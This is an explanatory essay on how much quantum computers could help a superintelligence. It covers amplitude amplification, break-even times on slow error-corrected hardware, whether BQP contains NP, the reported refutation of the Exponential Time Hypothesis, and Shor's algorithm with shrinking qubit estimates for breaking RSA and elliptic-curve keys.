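Suppose a heuristic turns a random seed into a guess that is right with probability $a$. A classical computer would have to run it about $1/a$ times, on average, to succeed. In amplitude amplification, a quantum computer runs the heuristic on a superposition of seeds, so the good guesses start with a total squared amplitude of $a$ rather than $1/N$. As in Grover's algorithm, it then alternates between flipping the sign of the good guesses' amplitudes and reflecting the whole state about the heuristic's starting state. Each reflection requires running the heuristic once backwards and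 once forwards. About $\frac{\pi}{4\sqrt{a}}$ rounds are enough.

A heuristic for the trillion-candidate search that guesses right once in a million tries needs about a million runs on a classical computer, roughly the same as the 785,000 rounds of a blind quantum search. With amplitude amplification, it needs about 785 rounds, or some 1,570 runs of the heuristic. The gains from skill and quantum speedup therefore multiply, so a superintelligence with a quantum computer could benefit from both.

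But a quantum computer helps less as the guesses get better. If the heuristic is right once in a hundred guesses, a classical computer needs about 100 runs and a quantum computer about 15, less than a sevenfold reduction. If a superintelligence could usually guess right within a few tries, a quantum computer would add almost nothing.

The heuristic must also run entirely on the quantum computer, without measurements. If it is a large neural network, every multiplication becomes a long series of error-corrected gates. The theorem applies to heuristics that make independent guesses from random seeds, so it doesn't directly cover a search that uses each failure to adjust the next guess.

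The same technique can also estimate probabilities. With classical sampling, making an estimate ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many samples. The quantum version, called amplitude estimation, needs only about ten times as many runs. This gives a quadratic speedup for simulations that average over many random cases, such as those banks use to price financial contracts.

### Whether the gain survives slow hardware

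The analysis so far counts checks but ignores how long each one takes, and the argument that slow hardware leaves only a small gain depends on that time. A common building block for checks is the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. In the surface code, the most studied form of error correction, each Toffoli gate uses up a "magic state", and making these states takes many qubits and a lot of time.

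Researchers at Google calculated what this does to quadratic speedups. Suppose a quantum algorithm needs $M$ checks of $t_Q$ seconds each, and a classical one needs $M^2$ checks of $t_C$ seconds each, spread over enough processors to run $S$ times faster. The quantum algorithm wins only if $M$ is greater than $t_Q S / t_C$. The shortest run at which it can break even is therefore

$$T^* = \frac{t_Q^2\, S}{t_C}$$

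Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated that a Toffoli gate on superconducting qubits would take about 170 microseconds. Their example of a very simple check uses only 100 such gates and would take 17 milliseconds. A 3 GHz processor core could do the same work in about 33 nanoseconds, assuming it needs a full clock cycle to match each Toffoli gate, which is generous to the quantum computer. Against that single core, the quantum computer would break even after 2.4 hours.

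McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues (2025) have since estimated a shorter gate time in *The Fast for the Curious*. They estimate that a logical gate takes 27.5 microseconds, based on 25 rounds of error correction lasting 1.1 microseconds each, in line with rounds already achieved on superconducting hardware. Break-even times depend on the square of the gate time, so they fall by a factor of nearly 40 if magic states arrive fast enough for Toffoli gates to run at this pace. The table applies both gate times to the simple check and to a more realistic example from Babbush and colleagues, in which each step of an optimisation method called simulated annealing takes about 2,600 Toffoli gates on a quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on a classical core.

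| Task and time per Toffoli gate | Against one core | Classical side 1,000 times faster | Classical side a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple check, 170 µs | 2.4 hours | 100 days | 280 years |
| Simple check, 27.5 µs | 4 minutes | 2.7 days | 7 years |
| Simulated annealing, 170 µs | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Simulated annealing, 27.5 µs | 8 days | 23 years | 23,000 years |

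For the trillion-candidate search, with the simple check and the faster gates, a quantum computer takes about 36 minutes to run the 785,000 rounds. That is faster than a single classical core, which needs 4.6 hours on average, but slower than a thousand cores, which need 17 seconds.

*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) reached a similar result by a different route. It compared one classical chip of the size used for AI with a hypothetical future quantum computer that had 10,000 logical qubits and a gate time of 10 microseconds, still almost three times faster than the 2025 estimate. For the quantum computer to pull ahead within about two weeks, each check could use at most 68 elementary logical operations, fewer than it takes to multiply two 16-bit decimal numbers. A neural network performs millions or billions of multiplications for each guess, so amplifying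 its guesses would be hopeless on such a machine.

Both calculations assume that classical chips can do much of the work in parallel. This is usually true of searches, but some checks consist of steps that must be done in order. Hoefler and colleagues found that each check could contain several thousand multiplications if the classical chip could do only one operation at a time, though they consider this case extremely unrealistic. If such problems exist, they are the ones a quadratic speedup would be most likely to help with.

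Hardware results from 2025 and 2026 improve the outlook but don't change the conclusion. In October 2026, Rosenfeld and Gidney reported in *Bringing the magic* that Google's hardware could perform magic state cultivation, which takes fewer resources to prepare the states that Toffoli gates use up. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), the method cut errors 40-fold and reached a fidelity of 99.99%, or roughly one faulty state in 10,000. Even the four-minute run in the table uses more than eight million Toffoli gates, so the states would need to be far more reliable.

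Other kinds of hardware are slower. The same paper estimates that a round of error correction takes 1 to 5 milliseconds on trapped ions, about 1,000 to 5,000 times longer than on superconducting qubits. If each gate takes 25 rounds of 1 millisecond, the break-even time for the simple check against one core rises from four minutes to about six years. Demonstrations remain tiny. In *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025), a Grover search succeeded 76% of the time on physical qubits. The version on logical qubits did worse and had not yet beaten the best classical strategy, which succeeds 46% of the time.

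So the small-gain view is right for blind search on the machines that engineers can now plan in detail, but this depends on the engineering, which a superintelligence might change. Halving the quantum gate time cuts the break-even time by a factor of four, while doubling the speed or number of classical processors only doubles it. Babbush and colleagues calculated that with gates 1,000 times faster than their original estimate, simulated annealing would break even in 7.7 hours against classical hardware running 1,000 times faster than one core. They thought gates that fast would probably take a major breakthrough. Error correction depends on measuring qubits and reacting to the results, so measurement time would limit gate speed even if classical processing were instant.

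A larger speedup would help more than faster gates. If a quantum computer needed only the fourth root of the number of classical steps, the 880,000 years in the table would shrink to 4.9 hours with the same 170-microsecond gates. The bound on queries rules this out for blind search, so a speedup this large has to come from structure in the problem.

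## Whether quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems

A quantum computer speeds up blind search only quadratically, so solving NP-complete problems in polynomial time would require a quantum algorithm that exploits the problems' structure. Most complexity theorists think no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that P differs from NP.

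### Why a proof is hard to find

A proof that BQP does not contain NP would also prove P ≠ NP. BQP contains all of P, so an NP problem outside BQP must lie outside P. But a proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself rule out quantum computers solving NP-complete problems quickly.

Likewise, a proof that BQP is larger than BPP would separate P from PSPACE, because both classes sit between those two.

In his 2007 blog post *A complexity theorist's (non)apology*, Aaronson defended his statement that it is "accepted" that quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems in a reasonable time. He compared this to biologists accepting that the Loch Ness monster doesn't exist. He argued that a fast quantum algorithm for these problems would have to be "radically different from anything that's yet been imagined".

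Readers objected in the comments that researchers had spent far less time looking for quantum algorithms than for classical ones, and that fewer absurd consequences would follow if BQP contained NP than if P equalled NP. One commenter who shared Aaronson's view put the evidence for P ≠ NP at "hundreds of tons" and the evidence that NP lies outside BQP at "a ton".

The same commenter used an argument about subroutines to doubt that BQP contains NP. A quantum computer gains nothing essential from calling another quantum computer as a subroutine. A machine that solves NP problems probably does gain from calling another such machine, because it can then answer questions in the polynomial hierarchy. This is a tower of classes that starts with NP and adds questions alternating between "is there" and "for every", such as whether there is a smaller circuit that matches a given circuit on every input.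 If BQP contained NP, repeating this step might put the whole hierarchy inside BQP, which seems implausible. The commenter admitted that the argument is not rigorous.

### Black boxes that separate the classes

Theorists can prove more if they give every computer access to an oracle, a black box it can query in a single step. They choose the oracle's contents so that one kind of computer succeeds and another fails.

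Suppose an oracle holds a list of $2^n$ entries for each length $n$, and each list is either all 0s or all 0s except for a single 1. Whether a list contains a 1 is an NP question, because anyone told the position of the 1 can check it with one query. By the bound on blind search, a quantum computer needs about $2^{n/2}$ queries to answer it. A theorist can therefore take each polynomial-time quantum algorithm in turn, pick a new length at which it makes too few queries, and fill in that list so that the algorithm answers wrongly. Every such algorithm then fails on at least one list, so NP is not contained in BQP relative to this oracle.

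Quantum computers have an advantage over classical ones relative to other oracles. According to *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (2026), the paper in which Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani defined BQP also gave an oracle that separates it from BPP. In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal gave a much stronger separation, with an oracle relative to which BQP contains a problem outside the entire polynomial hierarchy.

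Their problem is a version of Forrelation. The oracle holds two lists, $f$ and $g$, each with $N = 2^n$ entries equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The question is whether $g$ is correlated with a pattern computed from $f$, as measured by

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{N^{3/2}} \sum_{x,y} f(x)\,(-1)^{x \cdot y}\, g(y)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are positions written in binary, and $x \cdot y$ counts the places where both have a 1. A quantum computer starts with an equal superposition of positions, multiplies each amplitude by $f$, applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit, multiplies by $g$ and applies the Hadamard gates again. The amplitude of the outcome "all zeros" is then exactly $\Phi$. If the correlation is strong, the quantum computer can detect it in a few runs of two queries each. A classical computer needs roughly $\sqrt{N}/\log N$ queries, on the order of ten trillion for $n = 100$.

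Raz and Tal used a weaker correlation, which a quantum computer can still detect with a polynomial number of runs. A machine in the polynomial hierarchy that queries an oracle behaves like a circuit that reads both lists in full and has a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates. Raz and Tal proved that such circuits, even very large ones, can hardly tell the correlated lists from random ones.

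If P equalled NP, the whole hierarchy would shrink to P. Their result therefore suggests that a classical computer able to solve every NP-complete problem quickly might still be unable to simulate a quantum computer. Together, the two oracles suggest that neither NP nor BQP contains the other.

### How much to trust the black boxes

An oracle result rules out any proof of the opposite claim that would work for every oracle, but it doesn't settle which claim is true without an oracle. P, NP and BQP are all equal relative to an oracle that solves PSPACE-complete problems, so a proof that NP is not contained in BQP would need a technique that fails for some oracles.

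Oracle results have also pointed to the wrong answer. The oracle that puts BQP outside IP is one example, because IP contains BQP when there is no oracle. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives another example, which bears more directly on NP. A nondeterministic machine is an idealised computer that may guess at each step and succeeds if any series of guesses works. Simulating $t$ of its steps by trying all the guesses takes time that grows like $2^t$. The paper proves that an ordinary computer can do it in $2^{O(t/\sqrt{\log t})}$, where $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. With a random oracle, no such improvement is possible.

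This is a good reason to be cautious about oracle evidence on exact running times. It's a weaker reason to doubt the evidence on polynomial time, because the improvement is far smaller than a polynomial-time algorithm would need.

### Sampling experiments

The most direct evidence that quantum computers can outperform classical ones comes from experiments that solve no useful problem. In these experiments, a quantum computer runs a randomly chosen circuit many times and measures its qubits after each run. The task is to produce bit strings with the probabilities that the circuit determines.

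Theorists have a good argument that no classical program can sample exactly from the output of every quantum circuit in polynomial time. If one could, the probability of a given string would be the fraction of the program's possible coin-flip sequences that produce it. Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that a computer with access to an NP solver can estimate such fractions to within a few per cent. But in a quantum circuit, the probability comes from positive and negative amplitudes that may almost cancel, so estimating it that accurately is, in the worst case, as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem. Exact counting is enough to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. A classical sampler would therefore let a computer with an NP solver solve all of these problems, and the hierarchy would collapse to one of its lower levels, which most theorists think is almost as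 unlikely as P = NP.

Real machines are noisy, however, and extending the argument to approximate sampling takes further unproved assumptions. The experiments have also had a mixed record against classical competition:

- In 2019 Google's 53-qubit Sycamore chip produced a million samples in 200 seconds. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years, and IBM replied that 2.5 days would be enough. Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang later did an equivalent job in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors, and in 2024 a Chinese team with 1,432 processors beat Sycamore's own time.
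- From 2020, teams in China and Canada ran a similar task with particles of light. Changhun Oh and colleagues showed in 2024 that the loss of light in these experiments made the largest of them feasible to simulate.
- In December 2024 Google reported that its Willow chip had taken under five minutes on a sampling task that would occupy a leading supercomputer for $10^{25}$ years. Nobody can check so large an experiment directly, because that would mean calculating the probabilities classically, so the evidence comes from smaller and simpler circuits.
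- In October 2025 Google reported a measurement on 65 qubits that ran about 13,000 times faster than the estimated time on a supercomputer. A second quantum computer could repeat the measurement and compare the answer, which is not possible with random samples.

The classical successes weaken the claims made for particular experiments more than the case for quantum speedups in general, since larger and less noisy machines quickly make the task too hard for classical computers again. Noise is a more serious problem for the theory. Dorit Aharonov and colleagues showed in 2022 that if every gate has a fixed chance of error, a classical computer can sample from typical random circuits in polynomial time, though their method is too slow to use. A lasting advantage on this task would therefore need error correction. Even a perfect experiment would not show whether quantum computers can solve NP-complete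 problems, because there is no known way to use random samples to solve them.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many theorists assumed that classical algorithms for NP-complete problems could not improve much further. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had made this assumption precise in 1999 with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for some fixed $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest formulas with $n$ variables.

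Two AI models refuted it independently. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found one algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. OpenAI announced its model's result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Both algorithms run in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which improves to $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ if the number of conditions is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables. For large enough formulas, the exponent falls below $n/2$, so a classical computer beats Grover's $2^{n/2}$.

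Both algorithms count all the solutions to a formula. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. It has three switches and two rules: switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. If the rules had no switch in common, a computer could count the solutions to each rule separately and multiply the counts, but here they share switch 2.

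The method therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of switch 2, with weight $1 - T$, and switch 3, with weight $T$. The count then depends on $T$, and in this case it is $5 - 2T$. At $T = 1$ the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits into two easy parts, with $3 \times 1 = 3$ solutions. That value and the slope of $-2$ determine the line, which gives the true count of 5 at $T = 0$. For larger formulas the line becomes a curve, and the hard part of the proof is finding enough values of $T$ at which the problem nearly splits.

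This helps only on formulas with far more variables than the observable universe has atoms, which is roughly $2^{266}$. Szeider found that the method in the main text of OpenAI's paper is plain exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The lower figure given earlier, $2^{131071}$, applies to a faster version in an appendix and is only the size at which its shortcuts begin. Dias and Lima extracted the constants from the appendix and found that, for typical hard formulas, the proof guarantees an improvement on $2^n$ only if $n$ exceeds about $2^{5 \times 10^{11}}$. By the same calculation, it guarantees beating $2^{n/2}$ only if $n$ exceeds about $2^{2 \times 10^{12}}$.

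Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm does little better. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that it overtakes the best earlier methods at around $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables, and lowered that crossover point to $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$. Under his cost model, he also showed that no algorithm built on the same plan could help below about $2^{6000}$ variables. A superintelligence would need a new idea to make the result practical.

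### What the refutation means for quantum computers

The quantum advantage on 3-SAT has disappeared asymptotically. Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues (2026) note in *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* that the fastest known method had been a quadratic quantum speedup of classical backtracking (fixing variables one at a time and retreating from dead ends). That method still takes exponential time, so the new sub-exponential classical algorithms overtake it. For any formula that fits in a computer's memory, the comparison between quantum and classical search is unchanged.

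The counting algorithms can also simulate quantum circuits, because the sum over routes behind an amplitude can be written as a combination of solution counts. Meichanetzidis and colleagues calculated that for a circuit with $n$ qubits, this method beats storing all $2^n$ amplitudes only if the number of gates grows more slowly than $n\sqrt{\log n}$. Standard versions of Shor's algorithm use far too many gates, at least about $n^2 \log n$. An algorithm that only decided whether a solution exists, rather than counting solutions, would probably not be enough for the simulation, because even accurate estimates of the positive and negative parts of the sum could give a useless answer after the parts cancel.

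Many other NP-complete problems gain nothing from the refutation. As Computational Complexity explains, translating a problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the small saving disappears. An important case is circuit satisfiability, which asks whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. A translation creates a variable for every gate, so a circuit with $n$ inputs and, say, $n^2$ gates becomes a 3-SAT formula with about $n^2$ variables. Trying all $2^n$ inputs is then faster. The best general methods known for several problems compare as follows:

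| Problem | Classical steps | Quantum steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with $n$ variables | $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ | no better method known |
| Satisfiability of large circuits with $n$ inputs | about $2^n$ | about $2^{n/2}$ |
| Satisfiability with conditions of any length | about $2^n$ | about $2^{n/2}$ |
| Shortest tour of $n$ towns | about $2^n$ | about $1.73^n$ |

The speedup for tours is less than quadratic, because the classical method already avoids trying all $n!$ routes and quantum search can speed up only part of that method. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) confirm in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that it is still an open conjecture that classical computers need about $2^n$ steps when conditions can be of any length. *Harnessing problem structure for end-to-end quantum speed-ups* (2026) relies on this conjecture to argue for a quadratic advantage in choosing which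 of $a$ possible sites to open to serve customers at the lowest cost. A quantum search takes about $2^{a/2}$ steps, and a classical algorithm that took far fewer than $2^a$ steps would refute the conjecture.

Brunner and colleagues also point to a weaker hypothesis that has not been refuted since 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^c}$ steps for any fixed $c$ below 1, such as 0.99. Most hardness results that depended on the refuted hypothesis still follow from this one in slightly weaker form.

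### Problems beyond NP

Some problems look harder than anything in NP because a "yes" answer has no short proof. For example, showing that White can force a win at chess requires a reply to everything Black might do, not just one winning game.

The earlier example of chess in PSPACE capped the number of moves. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that without a cap, chess on an $n \times n$ board is among the hardest problems in EXPTIME, the class of problems that a classical computer can solve in exponential time. John Michael Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules. EXPTIME is provably larger than P, so no classical algorithm can solve these games in polynomial time on every board size. Nobody has proved this for quantum computers, but it would follow from a proof that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, because PSPACE contains BQP.

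Quantum computers can search game trees modestly faster than classical computers. If each turn offers two moves and there are $N$ ways for the game to end, a quantum algorithm needs about $\sqrt{N}$ steps and the best classical one about $N^{0.753}$. For a 40-turn game, that is about a million steps instead of a billion. Playing well is much easier than solving the game, and chess programs on ordinary computers already beat every human.

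Even a superintelligence with a quantum computer cannot solve undecidable problems. For example, no program can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, though a superintelligence could settle many individual equations, as mathematicians do.

Writing for PBS about what might lie beyond quantum computers, Aaronson explained that a time machine could force nature to solve NP-complete problems to keep history consistent. He suggested that this might be evidence that time machines are impossible.

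### What would settle the question

A polynomial-time quantum algorithm for map colouring, or any other NP-complete problem, would show that BQP contains all of NP. A superintelligence might find such an algorithm if one exists. A proof of P = NP would also show that BQP contains NP, but classical computers could then solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, so these problems would not be a reason to build a quantum computer.

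Proving that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every possible quantum algorithm is too slow. Such proofs have long been the hardest in the field, but AI systems produced two for classical computing in November 2026. One proved that VP ≠ VNP. The other, from OpenAI, showed that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^{9/4}$ steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

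Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. A proof of P ≠ NP now seems closer than it did in 2007, when he thought it might take centuries. Showing that quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently would take a further step, because the proof would also have to rule out algorithms that use interference.

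## Factoring, discrete logarithms and the codes that depend on them

Quantum computers probably can't solve NP-complete problems quickly, but a large one could factor large numbers quickly, and much of the world's encryption relies on factoring being slow. In public-key cryptography, each user publishes one key and keeps a related key private, so strangers can communicate securely without first meeting to share a secret. Anyone with enough computing time could work out the private key from the public one, so the system is safe only while nobody has that much. RSA, the oldest widely used system, relies on the difficulty of factoring, while elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the difficulty of a related problem, the discrete logarithm.

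### How the codes work

To make an RSA key, a user picks two large primes $p$ and $q$ and publishes their product $N$ together with a number $e$. The private key is a number $d$ such that $ed$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $(p-1)(q-1)$. A sender encrypts a message $m$, written as a number, by dividing $m^e$ by $N$ and keeping the remainder. The user recovers $m$ by raising this remainder to the power $d$, dividing by $N$ and keeping the new remainder.

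With $p = 3$ and $q = 11$, $N$ is 33 and $(p-1)(q-1)$ is 20. The values $e = 3$ and $d = 7$ work because $3 \times 7 = 21$, which is one more than 20. The message 4 becomes $4^3 = 64$, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, and $31^7$ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who factors 33 can calculate 20 and then $d$, as the user did. In real keys, $N$ usually has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. No published general method of reading RSA messages is faster than factoring $N$, though nobody has proved that factoring is necessary.

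A discrete logarithm is the exponent in a calculation with remainders. Dividing successive powers of 3 by 17 leaves remainders of 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15 and so on. The fourth remainder is 13, so the discrete logarithm of 13 is 4. Computers can raise a number to a huge power quickly by repeated squaring, but finding the exponent from the remainder is hard because the remainders follow no obvious order.

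Elliptic-curve systems replace the numbers with points on a curve, such as Bitcoin's $y^2 = x^3 + 7$. The coordinates are remainders on division by a 256-bit prime. A fixed rule "adds" any two points to give a third. The private key is a whole number $k$, and the public key is the point $kG$, the sum of $k$ copies of a standard point $G$. The best published classical methods need about $2^{128}$ steps to recover $k$. These keys protect web traffic, encrypted messages, electronic passports, software updates and most cryptocurrencies.

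### Shor's algorithm

Shor recalled in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022) that he solved the discrete logarithm problem first, and then found factoring fairly easy. In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, he begins by turning factoring into a search for a period. Choose a random number $a$ that shares no factor with $N$. The remainders of $1, a, a^2, a^3, \ldots$ on division by $N$ eventually return to 1 and then repeat. The period $r$ is the smallest positive number for which $a^r$ leaves a remainder of 1. If $r$ is even, then $N$ divides

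$$a^r - 1 = (a^{r/2} - 1)(a^{r/2} + 1)$$

Unless $N$ divides the second bracket, each bracket shares a factor with $N$, and Euclid's method for common factors finds that factor almost instantly. When $N$ is a product of two different odd primes, a random $a$ works at least half the time.

For $N = 15$ and $a = 7$, the remainders are 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13 and so on, so $r = 4$. For a 617-digit number the period can be hundreds of digits long, and listing the remainders is hopeless. A quantum computer finds it as follows, with the small case as the example:

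1. **Build a superposition.** The first register needs at least $N^2 = 225$ positions, so it has 8 qubits and 256 positions. Hadamard gates give every number $x$ from 0 to 255 an amplitude of $1/16$.
2. **Calculate the remainders.** The computer works out $7^x$ on division by 15 in a second register of 4 qubits. The values $x = 0, 4, 8, \ldots$ now go with 1, the values $1, 5, 9, \ldots$ with 7, and so on.
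3. **Measure the second register.** Suppose the result is 4. The first register then holds only the 64 numbers $2, 6, 10, \ldots, 254$, each with amplitude $1/8$. (Shor leaves this measurement to the end, which gives the same probabilities.)
4. **Apply the quantum Fourier transform** to the first register.
5. **Measure the first register** and work out the period from the result.

Measuring the first register straight after step 3 would be useless. It would give one of the 64 numbers at random, and the starting point of the sequence (here 2) changes from run to run, so the results would not reveal the spacing. The Fourier transform removes this problem. It gives each possible outcome $c$ the amplitude

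$$\frac{1}{16} \cdot \frac{1}{8} \sum_{j=0}^{63} e^{2\pi i (2+4j)c/256}$$

Each term in the sum is a complex number of size 1, which one can picture as an arrow. For $c = 64$, all 64 arrows point the same way, so the amplitude has size $64/128 = 1/2$. For $c = 1$, the arrows spread evenly round a circle and cancel. The only possible outcomes are 0, 64, 128 and 192, each with probability $1/4$. A different starting point would turn all the arrows by the same angle and leave the probabilities unchanged.

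| Outcome $c$ | $c/256$ | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No information, so run again |
| 64 | 1/4 | The denominator gives $r = 4$ |
| 128 | 1/2 | Suggests 2, which fails because $7^2$ leaves 4; doubling it gives $r = 4$ |
| 192 | 3/4 | The denominator gives $r = 4$ |

With $r = 4$, $7^{r/2} = 49$, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. Subtracting 1 from 4 and adding 1 to it gives 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

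The period usually doesn't divide the number of positions exactly, so the likely outcomes lie close to the ideal values. Shor illustrates this with a period of 10 and 256 positions, where outcomes cluster near multiples of 25.6. An outcome of 77 gives $77/256 \approx 0.3008$, and the classical method of continued fractions finds the nearby fraction $3/10$. A period of 10 occurs when factoring 33 with $a = 5$. Dividing $5^5$ by 33 leaves a remainder of 23. The neighbouring numbers 22 and 24 share the factors 11 and 3 with 33, which breaks the small RSA key above.

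The Fourier transform takes only 36 gates for 8 qubits. Nearly all the computation is in step 2, where the machine must do long multiplications in superposition. The number 15 is unusually easy because $7^4$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, so only the last two binary digits of $x$ matter.

To find a discrete logarithm, the $r$ for which $g^r = x$, the computer calculates $g^a x^{-b}$ for a superposition of all pairs of exponents $(a, b)$. Raising $a$ by $r$ and $b$ by 1 leaves the result the same, and Fourier transforms reveal this repeating pattern. The method also works on elliptic curves, where adding points replaces multiplication.

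### How the work grows with the size of the key

The best published classical method for large numbers is the number field sieve. Its running time grows roughly like

$$\exp\!\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3} (\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

This is slower than exponential growth in the number of digits but faster than any polynomial. The table compares it with the number of Toffoli gates in the quantum design from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019). The classical figures leave out a correction that the formula does not specify, so only their growth is reliable.

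| Bits in $N$ | Classical steps | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | $10^{26}$ | 0.4 billion |
| 2,048 | $10^{35}$ | 2.7 billion |
| 3,072 | $6 \times 10^{41}$ | 9.9 billion |

Going from a 1,024-bit number to a 2,048-bit one multiplies the classical work by about a billion and the quantum work by about seven. This is why slow gates, which cancel most quadratic speedups, matter much less here.

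AI has not publicly produced a faster classical algorithm for these problems. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number in September 2026, but Claude coordinated the computing and found no new algorithm. In November, Google Research published six AI-generated papers on the number field sieve. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, explained in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) that the papers prove the sieve's running time without the usual unproved assumptions but don't make it faster.

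### The falling cost of an attack

Gidney and Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in 8 hours. They assumed superconducting qubits on a flat grid, one error per 1,000 gates and a round of error correction every microsecond. In 2012, researchers assuming the same error rate and cycle time estimated that the task would take a billion qubits about a day.

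One saving came from looking for $p + q$ instead of the period. This sum is a fairly short discrete logarithm, so the exponents need about a quarter fewer qubits. For $N = 33$ the sum is 14, and 3 and 11 are the only two numbers that add to 14 and multiply to 33. Gidney and Ekerå also used look-up tables to merge several multiplications into one.

Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, kept the same hardware assumptions and cut the machine to a twentieth of the size. He built on a method by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher that replaces arithmetic on one enormous number with approximate arithmetic on many small remainders. This reduced the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400. Most of these are idle at any moment, and he stored the idle ones in a denser code that uses 430 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of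 1,352. He also used magic state cultivation to shrink the area that supplies Toffoli gates.

The 2025 design uses fewer qubits but takes longer. Each run takes about 12 hours, and the attack needs about nine runs, or five days in all. Multiplying qubits by days gives about 6 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and 4.5 million for the 2025 one, so the total effort fell by only a quarter. The smaller machine is still a large gain if size is the obstacle to building one. Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without assuming better hardware.

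Elliptic curves are an easier target than RSA because their keys are much shorter. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, designed an attack on 256-bit keys that takes either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Gidney's attack on RSA takes 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. They estimate that on hardware like Gidney's, their attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and run in 18 to 23 minutes. Half the calculation does not depend on the victim's key, so a machine that completed that half in advance could find the private key 9 to 12 minutes after receiving the public one.

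The team withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers. They instead published a zero-knowledge proof that lets outsiders check that a circuit of the stated size adds curve points correctly on 9,000 random inputs, without seeing it. The proof supports the gate and logical-qubit counts, but the physical-qubit count still depends on assumptions about hardware.

Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed those assumptions in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. They considered neutral atoms, which lasers can move so that distant qubits interact. This allows much denser codes, including one that stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones. The drawback is speed. They assume that a round of error correction takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than on superconducting qubits, and recent experiments on smaller systems took several milliseconds.

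| Target and year of estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Running time | Error rate per gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048, 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% |
| RSA-2048, 2025 | Superconducting | under 1 million | under a week | 0.1% |
| RSA-2048, 2026 | Neutral atoms | 102,000 | 97 days | 0.1% |
| 256-bit curve, 2026 | Superconducting | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | 0.1% |
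| 256-bit curve, 2026 | Neutral atoms | 26,000 | 10 days | 0.1% |

The thousandfold fall in the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA between 2012 and 2025 therefore came from better algorithms and error correction, with some help from allowing a longer running time. The further drop in 2026 came mostly from different hardware assumptions, since Cain and colleagues reused published circuits for Shor's algorithm. They estimate that as few as about 10,000 atoms could break an elliptic-curve key, though much more slowly than 26,000 could.

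All of these figures are for machines that nobody has built. In *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht points out that people still use RSA 32 years after Shor's discovery, and says that quantum engineers have never factored a number larger than 15. The estimates don't resolve this objection, because they depend on engineers being able to make thousands or millions of qubits and keep the error rate low.

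### Whether a superintelligence would need the quantum computer

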